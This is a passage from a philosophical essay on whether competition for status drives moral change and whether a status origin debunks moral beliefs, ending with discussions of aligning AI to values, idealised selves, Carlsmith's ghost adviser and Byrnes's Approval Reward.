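Sauer argues that social change is biased towards improvement, even though it has no final goal and nothing guarantees it. He does not believe in objective moral truths that people gradually discover. In his account, growing societies have to find ways for strangers to cooperate, which gives them a reason to extend moral concern beyond the family or tribe. People who meet others with different customs notice that their own are optional. A norm that benefits nobody is hard to pass on to the next generation and tends to disappear. Laws and institutions then preserve the improvements, so people need not work them out again.

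This process depends on unattractive habits in individuals, and Sauer concludes that conformity, deference and even gullibility can help a society to progress. He gives the example of the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who scrape, grate, wash and boil manioc over several days to remove its cyanide. A cook who left out a step would notice nothing wrong for years, so people stay healthy by following a recipe they do not understand. But the same habits also preserve harmful practices. The children of the parish learn the three-hour visit as faithfully as Tukanoan children learn to prepare manioc, and neither group can easily tell whether the last step is necessary.

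Sauer's mechanisms work best when the people whom a norm hurts can reject it or leave. He emphasises that people, unlike other animals, deliberately move to places where they expect fairer treatment and copy ways of life that seem better. A five-year-old girl whose feet were bound could neither reject the practice nor leave, because her parents chose for her. In such cases, a practice spreads if it suits the people who choose, and it can go on hurting everyone else for centuries.

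Sauer also argues that social movements improve society on balance, because failed movements change little and successful ones have lasting effects. This assumes that the successful movements are usually good, but the men who promoted widow chastity had lasting effects too. He concedes that very little progress happened for most of human history, and suggests that it comes in bursts that start slowly, accelerate and then level off. This may be right, but it allows a defender of progress to treat any period of stagnation as the flat part of such a curve.

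A recent exchange raises another difficulty for explaining moral progress by what suits people. The anthropologist Manvir Singh has proposed that people keep and pass on practices that seem useful for their own goals, which would explain why distant cultures arrive at similar ones. *Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (Cambridge University Press, July 2026), a commentary, accepts that this model explains convergence but denies that it explains moral progress. It argues that people departed on principle from what served their own group when they granted moral status to outsiders or gave up cruel punishments, and that empathy, reflection and supporting institutions made this possible.

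If the commentary is right, progress goes against self-interest and could be lost when those supports weaken. Sauer's Magdeburg example suggests that some reforms also benefit the people who adopt them, so the commentary probably does not hold for every case. Even when a change does go against self-interest, it may not be for the better. A costly signal of virtue also appears to go against self-interest, and a woman who cut flesh from her arm went further against hers than most reformers do.

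### Two standards that need no endpoint

Someone can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would be. A doctor who sets a broken leg has made the patient better, though she may have no idea what perfect health is. The philosopher Philip Kitcher takes a similar view of values in *Progressive Valuation*, a draft chapter. He thinks people make progress when they overcome deficiencies in how they judge, choose and live, and he rejects the idea that values exist in a separate realm, waiting to be discovered. Progress must change conduct as well as opinion, and the change must remain justified as people continue to examine and revise their practices. Their methods of examination can improve too.

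This standard suits a case like foot-binding, where people could point to the injury and to a way of preventing it. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as a problem. The officials who honoured faithful widows thought remarriage was the problem and would have counted every chaste widow as part of the solution. Kitcher's requirement that a change remain justified is meant to catch such mistakes, but it cannot if later generations judge by a standard that the same competition has shaped.

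Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe a kind of progress in which morality restricts people less. They call a moral rule that restricts people without justification a surplus moral constraint. They call it proper de-moralization when people rightly stop treating harmless conduct as wrong. Their examples include lending money at interest, marrying someone of another race, sex before marriage and refusing to die for one's king. Surplus constraints can persist in a person's conscience after the law has changed. A gay man whose country no longer punishes him may still deny himself love because he believes it is sinful.

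People keep such rules for several reasons. Some rules once distinguished a group from its rivals, as the biblical ban on cooking a young goat in its mother's milk may have done. Others may mainly teach obedience, as parade-ground drill does for soldiers who will never use those movements in battle. Others suited conditions that have since changed. Rules can arise in any of these ways without competition for status, although once a rule exists, people can compete to be the strictest in observing it.

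By this standard, a stricter morality can be a worse one. Parishioners who see eleven hours as an advance on two would have to ask whether the extra nine help the sick. If the patients would rather sleep, requiring those hours is a surplus constraint, and dropping it would be progress even though the parish would feel it was becoming lax.

Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that more liberty is not always progress, since people can abandon a rule that they ought to keep. They assume a broadly liberal point of view, and they expect conservatives to doubt that anyone can reliably tell an unnecessary moral rule from a valid one. Also, in a group that admires people for having no old-fashioned scruples, someone can gain status by dropping another scruple, whether or not that scruple protected anybody.

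### The view from the present

Whatever standard people use, they learned it in their own time, so it is not surprising that history seems to lead up to them. Suppose a society's values follow a random walk, and its members judge each earlier period by how close its values were to theirs. With steps of one unit, the values of 100 steps ago will typically be 10 units away, those of 25 steps ago 5 units, and those of 4 steps ago 2 units. The past will look like a long approach to the present, as it would have wherever the walk had ended.

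*Value evolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the extreme form of this objection, claiming that there can be no evidence that morality has improved. It challenges readers to describe a society that believes for a hundred years that its ancestors had better values, yet does not adopt them. One reader pointed out that the ancient Greeks and Hindus thought the world had declined from a better age. Another replied that those peoples believed they were failing to live up to a standard they shared with their ancestors, which is different from believing their ancestors had a better one.

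A third reader imagined time travel between ancient Rome and the present. A modern visitor to Rome would be horrified by slavery and the gladiators. A Roman visitor to the present might mostly be surprised that people could feed and entertain themselves without them, because he had thought slavery necessary rather than good in itself. If so, the two ages disagree less about values than about what is possible, and the Roman could recognise the change as an improvement. Others doubted that he would, and one gave the example of a racist grandmother, who might not see moral change as progress.

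The objection also affects the odds of 1 in 512, which mean something only if there is a reason to group the nine liberal outcomes together other than that they happened. Huemer's reason is that they all express respect for persons as equals. This is a fair point, but people tend to find their own morality coherent. A Ming official could have said that the loyal minister, the devoted son and the faithful widow all express a single ideal of fidelity, and he might have seen growing devotion to that ideal as progress.

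Sauer replies that people also judge old science by present standards, and nobody concludes that physics has not advanced. He adds that the present moral standard is not arbitrary, because it grew out of the old one as people found faults in it and tried something else. The comparison with physics helps less than he suggests, because a physicist can predict an eclipse and an opponent can check the prediction. The parish's eight-hour standard also grew out of its two-hour standard, over generations of sincere people. Anyone who wants to show that a standard developed through learning therefore has to say what people learned.

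In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and the long-term future, uses "moral progress" to mean only those changes that a person considers improvements, perhaps because they came from better knowledge or reasoning. He expects most readers to count greater acceptance of homosexuality as one of them. He does not try to refute someone who calls it a random change, and regards that disagreement as too deep for his argument to resolve. This position is candid, but it offers little to someone who already doubts her own sense of what counts as an improvement.

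To avoid relying on our approval of the present, we can judge a change by what earlier people wanted, or by what the people it affected would have chosen. Parents who bound their daughters' feet wanted them to marry well and be respected. After the custom collapsed, girls could have both without the pain, so the parents could have recognised the change as an improvement by their own standard. Enslaved people did not need modern values to want their freedom.

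Other changes offer no such test. In many places, people once thought that a decent person kept in touch with her second cousins, but many of their descendants could not name one. Buchanan and Powell might say this change freed people from a surplus constraint, while an ancestor might say people had forgotten a real duty. Some of the cousins are probably lonelier and others relieved, and it is not obvious whose judgment should decide whether the change was progress.

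## Whether a status origin discredits a moral belief

People who cannot agree on whether a moral change was an improvement sometimes ask why anyone came to believe in it. If a belief caught on because it won admiration, a critic may conclude that nobody has a good reason to hold it. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses its justification because its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Applied to status, it has two premises and a conclusion:

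1. The belief spread because it brought standing to the people who held it.
2. Standing does not track moral truth, so the belief would have brought just as much standing if it had been false.
3. Therefore, people are not justified in holding the belief unless they have independent support for it.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of a debunking argument. The first premise is a claim about what explains a belief, and the second is that this cause is "off track", meaning that it does not lead people towards the truth. Kahane is mainly concerned with arguments that trace moral beliefs to natural selection, but he notes that critics have long made the same kind of argument using historical causes. Nietzsche, for example, traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak.

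Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, developed one of the most ambitious versions. She argues that natural selection has strongly shaped what people value, because creatures that cared nothing for their own survival or their young left few descendants. Anyone who believes that some moral truths hold regardless of what people value must explain how those truths relate to this influence. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to values that match them. The alternative is that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, people who valued their children protected them, which helped their descendants survive whether or not the value was correct.

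Street doubts that reflection can correct for natural selection's influence on people's values, because they can judge their values only by other values they hold. If selection has distorted all of them, the values they use to judge are distorted too.

Street adds that another cause could replace natural selection in her argument if it affected our values widely enough to put most of them in doubt, and if the best explanation of its influence is not that it led people to the truth. Competition for status probably fails the first condition, since people would still fear pain and love their children if nobody were watching. The argument from status therefore works best against particular beliefs. People can then judge those beliefs by their other values, although Street would say that evolution has contaminated those too.

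### Causes and reasons

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kahane's example is a suggestion that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if he did, a critic has to find fault with the reasons he gave for them. But a woman who settled a question by flipping a coin, and later remembers doing so, cannot reasonably go on believing the answer.

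Marx gave reasons that other people can examine, while the woman has only the coin to support her belief. Moral beliefs are often more like hers than one might expect, because people who defend them eventually run out of reasons and rely on intuition. A parishioner who thinks a decent person visits the sick for three hours a week may be able to say only that two hours seems rather little. If it seems little because of the competition in her parish, her belief has lost its only support.

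She could still find better support for her belief later. Suppose she began visiting patients to win admiration, then noticed that those with regular company slept better and ate more. Her belief is now based on something other than her standing. But Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the motive that produced a belief also determines which arguments a person finds for it. If she would have found some reason for three hours however the patients fared, her new reason does not explain why she holds the belief. It may still be a good reason, and her neighbours can examine it without knowing her motives.

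A successful debunking argument also leaves open whether the belief is true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The trees may still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a reason to think so. Similarly, a parish may owe its sick eleven hours a week even if its members believe this only because they competed for status.

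### Whether status explains the belief

The first premise requires that the off-track cause leave no room for anything that leads to the truth, so showing that status played some part is not enough. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not count against his belief. Similarly, a woman who bought Wedgwood's cameo because it was fashionable might then have read Equiano's account of his captivity and been horrified. Fashion would have led her to the book, but she would have come to think slavery wrong because of what she read in it.

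Many British people disliked slavery long before opposing it brought them much credit. Appiah similarly observes that in several moral revolutions, honour moved people to act on arguments they had known for years. In such cases, status may explain when people acted and how many joined in, but not why they held the belief, so the first premise of the debunking argument is false.

The argument is stronger against the cult of widow suicide. People had long admired faithful widows, but the men of Changshu singled out the most extreme cases and gained reputations and official notice by doing so. Status explains well why they raised the standard, even if it does not explain why people valued fidelity at all.

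The argument applies to sincere beliefs too. A child who grows up in the parish may believe in three hours because her elders taught her to, without wanting to impress anyone. But if her elders had no better evidence than their neighbours' approval, she has inherited the belief but no reason for it. How a belief spread therefore matters, as well as why each person now holds it.

In most cases, status will be one cause among several. Kahane suggests that when evolution has influenced only some of our values, and we can roughly tell how much, we should lower our confidence in proportion. The same rule seems right for status, but it is hard to apply. Nobody has measured how much of a lifelong moral conviction comes from wanting approval, so a critic who asserts the first premise is mostly guessing.

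### Credit in science

Scientists also compete for status, and few people conclude from this that physics is baseless. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit for it. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that this benefits society by giving researchers a reason to divide their efforts sensibly among different approaches. Society gains from that division because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little.

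Suppose four teams want to develop a vaccine, and the first to succeed gets the credit. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of working and method B a 30 per cent chance, independently of each other. If a method works, every team using it succeeds, and all the successful teams are equally likely to finish first. When all four use A, each has a 15 per cent chance of the credit. A team that switches to B raises its chance to 16.5 per cent, mainly because it has no rivals if A fails. A team that cares only about credit will therefore switch, which raises the chance that somebody produces a vaccine from 60 to 72 per cent.

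Vanity does some good here because a team gets credit only if its vaccine works. If the first team to announce a vaccine got the credit whether or not it protected anyone, all four would announce one as soon as they could. Competition for status can therefore lead people towards the truth if they have to pass a suitable test to win. A critic has to defend the second premise of the debunking argument for each status game, because it is not true of status in general.

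The test often works badly even in science. *Novelty versus Replicability* objects that Strevens's defence assumes other scientists could repeat the findings, while the priority rule discourages them from trying, because they would get little credit for coming second. Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan modelled this competition in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, according to Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021). Strevens's conclusion about the division of labour is also open to dispute. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that models like his behave quite differently under slightly weaker assumptions, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

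### What could serve as a test in ethics

*Strevens on scientific explanation*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the argument that it would be hard for scientists to replace a strict test with admiration for whoever comes closest to the truth, because they all have interests in their own field. Most evidence is vague enough for those interests to affect how people read it. Experiments and mathematical proofs are harder to interpret to suit oneself. Ethics has some tests this firm, though not many.

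Many moral demands depend on facts. The parish can find out whether longer visits help the sick, just as Clarkson found out what happened aboard slave ships. The people a demand affects can also say what they want. Anyone can test a principle for consistency, which is the closest thing ethics has to a proof. When Lu Xun asked why the duty of chastity fell only on women, its defenders had to find a relevant difference between widows and widowers or give up part of their view.

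Each of these tests has gaps. Facts about recovery do not settle how much a patient's recovery is worth compared with a visitor's evening. The people affected may be dead, like the widow Qian, or may have absorbed the norm, like T'ien's relative, who was proud of cutting her arm. An inconsistency can also be fixed in more than one way. If the parish gives eleven hours to the sick and none to prisoners, it could start visiting the prison or visit the hospital less.

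A test also does little to change how people compete for status unless they lose standing when they fail it. Patients could rate their visitors, but if the congregation still admired whoever stayed longest, nobody would have much reason to read the ratings. If visitors did compete for good ratings, they would pay more attention to what the patients wanted, although some might find that flattery was the quickest way to get them.

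Ordinary admiration may be a weak test of whether a norm is good. People tend to admire those who help them, so if helping people is good, people will gain status at least partly for doing good. Suppose good norms have a 60 per cent chance of catching on and bad ones 30 per cent. Someone who first thought a norm equally likely to be good or bad should think it two-thirds likely to be good once it has caught on. If good and bad norms caught on equally often, she would learn nothing from its success. Admiration should be better evidence when the admirers live with the results. Ji Chi's readers could admire Qian's death at no risk to themselves, so their approval was poor evidence that it was good.

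### Levy's defence of virtue signalling

Accusing someone of virtue signalling, or displaying virtue to gain standing, usually means accusing them of a kind of hypocrisy. The philosopher Neil Levy responds in *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?* that such signals provide higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person has judged a question rather than about the question itself. Suppose a diner works out that she owes £23, but four friends at the table each work out that she owes £28. Their answers don't show her where she went wrong, but they give her a good reason to check. Similarly, if many people confidently condemn something she thinks is harmless, she has some reason to suspect that she has missed something. This can be true even if they speak up partly to win approval, as long as they say what they believe.

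Agreement is stronger evidence when each person has worked out the answer independently. Suppose ten people face a moral question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If they judge separately and all agree, a listener who started with no opinion can be about 98 per cent confident in their answer. If nine of them copied the first, she can be only 60 per cent confident. Even a seven-to-three split among people who judged separately would be better evidence than that, since she could be about 84 per cent confident in the majority's answer. If the first speaker was only guessing what the others would admire, and the rest copied, nobody has judged the moral question and their agreement is no evidence of what is right.

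Competition for status encourages this kind of copying. Tosi and Warmke describe people who wait to hear which position their group admires before taking one. Many students at Willer's wine tasting went along with a majority the experimenters had invented. In a related reply to Levy, *What's wrong with virtue signaling?* argues that virtue signalling tends to undermine the evidence people normally get from one another's testimony. Listeners also have trouble telling conviction from display, since people who want to look righteous have a reason to sound surer than they are.

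Levy could rightly answer that copying is rarely complete, because people choose whom to copy and some refuse. This suggests that dissent can be more informative than agreement. When everyone gains by praising three-hour visits, one more person's praise gives a listener almost no information. A respected parishioner who says that the patients look tired, and loses friends over it, is more likely to have thought about the matter for herself. But even she may be seeking admiration from another group, such as the nurses.

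Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that it can be reasonable to revise a moral judgement because of what others say, but never to form one on that basis. On this view, a woman who thinks two hours enough should reconsider when her neighbours insist on three, but a newcomer with no opinion should not simply adopt theirs. Dutilh Novaes, in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, raises a further difficulty for Levy's later book *Bad Beliefs*, which treats social cues as higher-order evidence in a sense that seems to differ from the ones other philosophers use.

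### Whether the argument proves too much

People also gain standing by keeping promises and being kind to children. If a status origin discredits the belief that a decent person visits the sick for eleven hours a week, it may also discredit the belief that she should visit for two hours, or that the sick deserve any company. Moderate people are open to the same objection, because some groups admire moderation.

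Kahane raises the same problem for the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer thinks that evolution explains our special concern for relatives but not an equal concern for everyone, and that it therefore discredits only the special concern. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody tells him his backyard is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for relatives, extending that concern to strangers will not rescue it. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) further argues that either the evolutionary argument against partiality succeeds, and we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad, or we can defend that conviction, and the argument fails.

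The argument from status might survive if it challenges only the rise in a standard. In the parish model, competition explains why the standard for visiting the sick rose from two hours to eleven, but the original two came from sympathy or an old rule. A critic can therefore say that the nine extra hours need independent support without casting doubt on visiting the sick. This limited version seems to be the most defensible.

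This argument still relies on trusting sympathy more than approval, and Street would ask why anyone should, since sympathy also has an evolutionary origin. One answer is that a visitor's sympathy grows when a patient is in pain and fades when he is comfortable, whereas her standing depends on what the other visitors do. Sympathy therefore responds to something that almost any plausible morality counts as important, though this does not prove that it leads to moral truth. One of its faults is that it is usually stronger for a patient the visitor can see than for one she has only heard about.

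Critics of status-seeking have status motives too. In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling* (2023), Levy argues that people also seek status by advertising their supposed intellectual virtues. He argues that this is much more likely to do harm than moral display, because it draws attention away from real expertise and gives contrarian opinions too much prominence. One warning sign is that someone quickly offers opinions on each newly fashionable topic without relevant expertise. A writer who exposes the vanity behind other people's morals may gain this kind of status on a forum such as LessWrong, as Dai acknowledged of his own group.

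If her motives do not refute her, because others can check her arguments, the parishioners deserve the same treatment. They may have wanted admiration and still noticed something true about the sick. Pointing to status can show that a belief needs a closer look and that its popularity does not support it, but it cannot replace examining the reasons on either side.

### Realism, attitudes and scepticism

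How much the argument establishes depends on what moral truth is. It fits best with moral realism, because if there are objective moral truths, status can either track them or fail to. Realists have answered Street in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma whether a certain normative claim is true or false.

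Even if these replies succeed against Street, they do not easily protect beliefs that come from competition for status. Evolution gave people everywhere broadly similar feelings about pain and their own children. But status games often reward opposite positions, as when one generation of Chinese writers gained standing by promoting the cult of chastity and another by attacking it. The two generations cannot both have been tracking the same truth. Huemer's evidence that moral views have converged would help a realist here only if people had not simply copied whoever had prestige.

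The argument loses much of its force if value depends on attitudes. Street holds such a view and uses her dilemma to support it. On the version she describes, a moral judgement is true for a person if they would hold it in reflective equilibrium, that is, after adjusting their particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. Evolution, upbringing and status may all have supplied the person's starting attitudes, but there is no separate truth that they could have caused the person to miss. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where nobody thinks the rules for setting a table are mistaken because they came from custom, since custom is what makes them the rules.

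Kahane draws an odd consequence from this. Two people could hold the same moral belief for the same reasons, yet learning its origin might oblige only one of them to give it up, merely because they disagree about what moral claims mean.

Dale and Saad show, however, that a belief's origin can matter even if attitudes settle what is right. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief if she had full information, including how it evolved. If moral truth depends on what she would accept after reflecting on that information, evidence of the belief's origin is evidence against it. A parishioner might likewise stop believing in the eleven-hour standard if she learned that rivalry had produced it. Or she might be glad of the rivalry because it had made her kinder. On views that define value by idealised attitudes, the status argument would succeed only in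 the first case.

A moral sceptic, who thinks no moral belief is justified, will accept the conclusion without the argument. But she cannot use it to show that the parish has gone too far, because her scepticism also covers the belief that two hours is enough. Richard Joyce, who argues for moral scepticism from the evolution of the moral sense, suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. Parishioners who did so could ask whether the eleven-hour rule served their purposes well enough to justify the time it took. Kahane notes that this works only if people still have reasons that do not depend on morality, such as those based on their desires. A sceptic about all value could not call a fiction useful, because she would have no grounds for thinking one result better than another.

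### Whether to align an AI to debunked values

Dale and Saad ask what developers of powerful AI systems should do if an evolutionary argument debunks some human values. They describe an engineer who, while deciding which values to give a system, finds that her evidence discredits her own values. They think it would be wrong to say she should give the system those values anyway. The same question arises if she learns that her values spread mainly because holding them won people admiration.

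Someone who suspects that status shaped some of her values cannot simply discard them all, because learning a value's origin makes her less confident in it without showing that it is wrong. Suppose her confidence in a strict moral rule falls from 80 to 55 per cent. If she thinks people should act on whichever moral view is most likely to be true, she will still follow the rule. If she thinks they should also weigh how bad each possible mistake would be, the 45 per cent chance that the rule is wrong may be enough to change her decision.

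Dale and Saad recommend building systems that err toward changing their values too little, rather than too much, in response to such arguments. An incorrect response could make a safe system dangerous, and a correct one would not be enough to fix a system that was already dangerous. For example, a system that discarded every value people admire in one another would discard honesty and kindness.

This caution could leave an escalated value in place, so Dale and Saad also want human overseers to be able to correct the system. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. Such a parliament might protect well against an argument that misleads only some members, but it would protect less well against a moral fashion they all share. If all the members had learned their values from people competing in the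 same status game, their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the nine people who copied the first speaker. Overseers who had grown up with the same values might also see nothing to correct.

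## Whether an idealised self would still want status

Someone who suspects that competition has shaped her values could ask what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. Several philosophers hold that what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on the answer. They disagree about how much the imagined self should differ from the real one. Dai has complained that these philosophers pay too little attention to the role of status in morality.

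### What idealisation changes and keeps

In Peter Railton's article *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so on Railton's theory these are better for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

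Lonnie-Plus has better information, but he starts from Lonnie's own desires. If Lonnie wants to be admired, information may change how he seeks admiration without making him want it less. Idealisation could change him more on Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that a fully rational person's desires are coherent. He expects fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in a given situation.

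Both theories ask what the ideal self would advise, which can differ from what it would do. Smith later used the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if the real player walks over, he will hit the man with his racket, so the calm self would tell him to leave the court. Similarly, an adviser who cared nothing for status could recommend a life with some status because the person being advised wants it. He might tell the retired teacher to join a group that admires good listeners, where her ambition would do the patients more good.

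Railton and Smith imagine a single adviser for each person, whereas Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) considers everyone together. It proposes an AI guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky included the condition about growing up together because he did not want to predict what each person would decide alone in a padded cell. He wanted to include the ways people make one another kinder. But people who grow up together also compete for one another's admiration, and the condition does not separate the effects of that competition from the influences that make people kinder.

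### Enoch's question and Carlsmith's three problems

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should prefer the attitudes of an idealised self. A woman who wants to know the time should trust someone with a reliable watch and good eyesight, because that person is more likely to get it right, and the right time does not depend on anyone's opinion. A philosopher who thinks that ideal attitudes make things valuable cannot give the same kind of reason, because on her view there is no independent value for the ideal self to detect. Enoch suspects that such philosophers idealise only to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that milk is good for Lonnie.

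A realist can say that idealisation makes people better judges of value. But to work out whether an idealised self would still want status, she has to know whether people judge better without that desire. This is hard to check when people disagree about which judgements are correct.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined to define value by idealised attitudes, discussed these difficulties in a 2021 essay. He thinks some idealisation is easy to justify. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings. Better information would save Alfred from wasting his afternoons in the park. In another example, closer to the subject of status, Betty is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If she knew this, she would reject her passion.

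Unlike Alfred, Betty need not be wrong about the outside world, and her cause may do as much good as she thinks. She rejects her passion because she disapproves of where it came from, but another woman who learned the same thing about herself might be grateful to Beatrice. What happens to a value that began in a wish for status therefore depends on what the person thinks of such values, as well as on what they learn.

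Carlsmith finds three general problems with letting an idealised self decide. One is circularity. People can disagree with themselves about how to reflect, and asking an idealised self to choose the method only helps if they already know how to idealise. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. A method also needs more than the approval of the self it produces, because brainwashing can win that approval too. Suppose the parish decides that the best way to reflect on visiting the sick is to spend a year among its most devoted visitors. Anyone who comes back convinced of the eleven-hour standard will probably also think that the year was an excellent way to reflect.

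The problem of indeterminacy is that there may be no single idealised self. A person might reach different values depending on which book she read first or her mood when she heard an argument. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether reading it would teach her something or corrupt her, and she knows that afterwards she would say it had taught her something. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that his present self cannot understand. His present self would prefer happy puppies, and cannot tell whether the larger mind has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

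Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean the habit of treating the idealised self as an authority to find and obey. Suppose a man believes he should do whatever he would do with full information, and then he gets it. Under his theory, he should now do whatever he would do in exactly this situation, but that is what he was trying to decide, so at some point he has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by such choices, and that they can treat imagined selves as advisers they don't have to follow. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend would be free to reject that self.

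Carlsmith thinks idealisation can still be useful despite these problems. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. The desire for status is a harder case because it is common, and plausible versions of the same person could easily disagree about it.

### The ghost outside society

Carlsmith himself likes to imagine a ghost as his adviser. It can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and watch how events would have gone if something had been different. It has unlimited patience, and he says he trusts it partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

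In comments on the essay, Dai asked whether an idealised self should live in a world where people still use morality to cooperate, attack rivals and gain status. Carlsmith replied that this was up to the person idealising. His own ghosts stand outside society, so they have little need to signal to anyone. He added that they start with his present values, which he acquired in a society where people use morality in all three ways.

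Dai then asked whether the ghost inherits a desire for status, and how this would affect its thinking. Carlsmith said that at first it wants status as much as he does, but cannot have the ordinary kind. It could imagine the admiration of hypothetical peers, or try to raise the standing of the Joe it left behind. But he thought it would gradually lose interest in Joe, because from outside it would see him as one creature among very many. It could still take his desire for status into account when advising him.

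Dai didn't find this persuasive. He saw no reason to imagine his own idealised self this way unless some normative fact, a truth about what people ought to do, required it. He remained unsure what idealisation should do about status.

Carlsmith may be right about how his ghost would feel, but he is predicting the feelings of only one imagined person. A monk who withdraws to a cave may forget his reputation, or he may spend thirty years imagining that people at home admire him for withdrawing. Even if most people's ghosts lost interest in status, Dai's question would remain, because solitude changes people in other ways too. A ghost that has watched humanity for ten thousand years might also lose interest in its own children, which most parents would count as damage. Anyone who calls the first loss an improvement and the second damage is judging them by values that did not come from the ghost.

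Dai and Carlsmith also disagree about how much to conclude from an unsolved problem. Carlsmith rejects the form of realism that he thinks most realists want, partly because its defenders cannot explain how people would come to know moral facts. Dai regards their failure as weak evidence against realism, since people may not be clever enough to have found the explanation yet. He therefore thinks there may be a fact about how to idealise. Neither claims to know what such a fact would imply about status.

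### If the idealised self keeps the desire

Suppose idealisation gives people more information, time and intelligence, but leaves them wanting status as much as before. If they reflect together, they may compete to show the finest moral judgement, and their greater intelligence would make them better at competing. A clever speaker can find a fault in a moral position that nobody noticed before, but can also invent one and argue for it well.

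Some of the limits on competition would also disappear. In the parish model, with k at 0.1, the limited time in a week stops the standard at ten hours. If idealised people never tire and have few other demands on their time, k might fall to 0.02, which would raise the limit to fifty hours. People who only discuss what a decent person owes the sick do not have to visit, so the time limit would not apply to them. With neither this limit nor an anchor, the standard rises by an hour each time the group revises it in light of what everyone does, so a hundred revisions would take it from two hours to 102.

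Idealised people might stop this, since they would understand the competition much better than real parishioners do. They would know that nobody gains from the hour each person adds to impress the others, and they could all agree to give it up. They would also know how the patients were doing, which could replace a lost anchor. But they would give up only the conduct they recognised as competition. If they had come to believe that eleven hours was right, they would see no reason to include those hours in the agreement.

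A self that reflects alone avoids some of this, but it has nobody to point out its mistakes. It can also compete in front of an imaginary audience. Storr thought that people who do good in secret enjoy imagined approval, and Carlsmith's ghost could enjoy the imagined approval of its hypothetical peers.

### If someone removes the desire

One could instead design the procedure so that the idealised self no longer wants status. The designer would have to give a reason beyond the fact that wanting status distorts judgement. Sympathy also distorts judgement, for instance by leading people to favour the patient in the next room over one in another country, and few people want to remove sympathy.

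A better reason might be that people would rather not want status. Betty disapproves of holding a value to impress Beatrice, and CEV would make people more like the people they wish they were. But the wish to be indifferent to status may come from a wish to be admired, since many groups look up to people who seem not to care what others think.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make AI safer, proposes that nearly everyone has an innate source of motivation that he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when their friends, or people they admire, seem pleased with them, and bad when those people seem displeased. Imagining such a reaction produces a fainter version of the same feeling. Byrnes would not be surprised if many people imagined these reactions ten thousand times a day, often without noticing. He thinks Approval Reward produces the desire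 for prestige, the habit of following norms, and pride in following them when nobody is looking.

Byrnes gives the example of a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire outdoor life and look down on reading, he will probably come to think of walking as what he really wants and reading as a weakness. Among bookish friends, he would think the opposite. Byrnes expects this to affect what the man wants to want, what he uses willpower for, and how he would change himself if he could.

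A month later, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes wrote that the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols. Reflection helps people act on these desires and overrule urges such as a craving for sweets. If he is right, idealisation may give the wish for approval more influence, and the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" would make this worse. Approval also affects whom people admire, and so what they feel proud of. Byrnes thinks this loop can mildly fix a person's desires in place.

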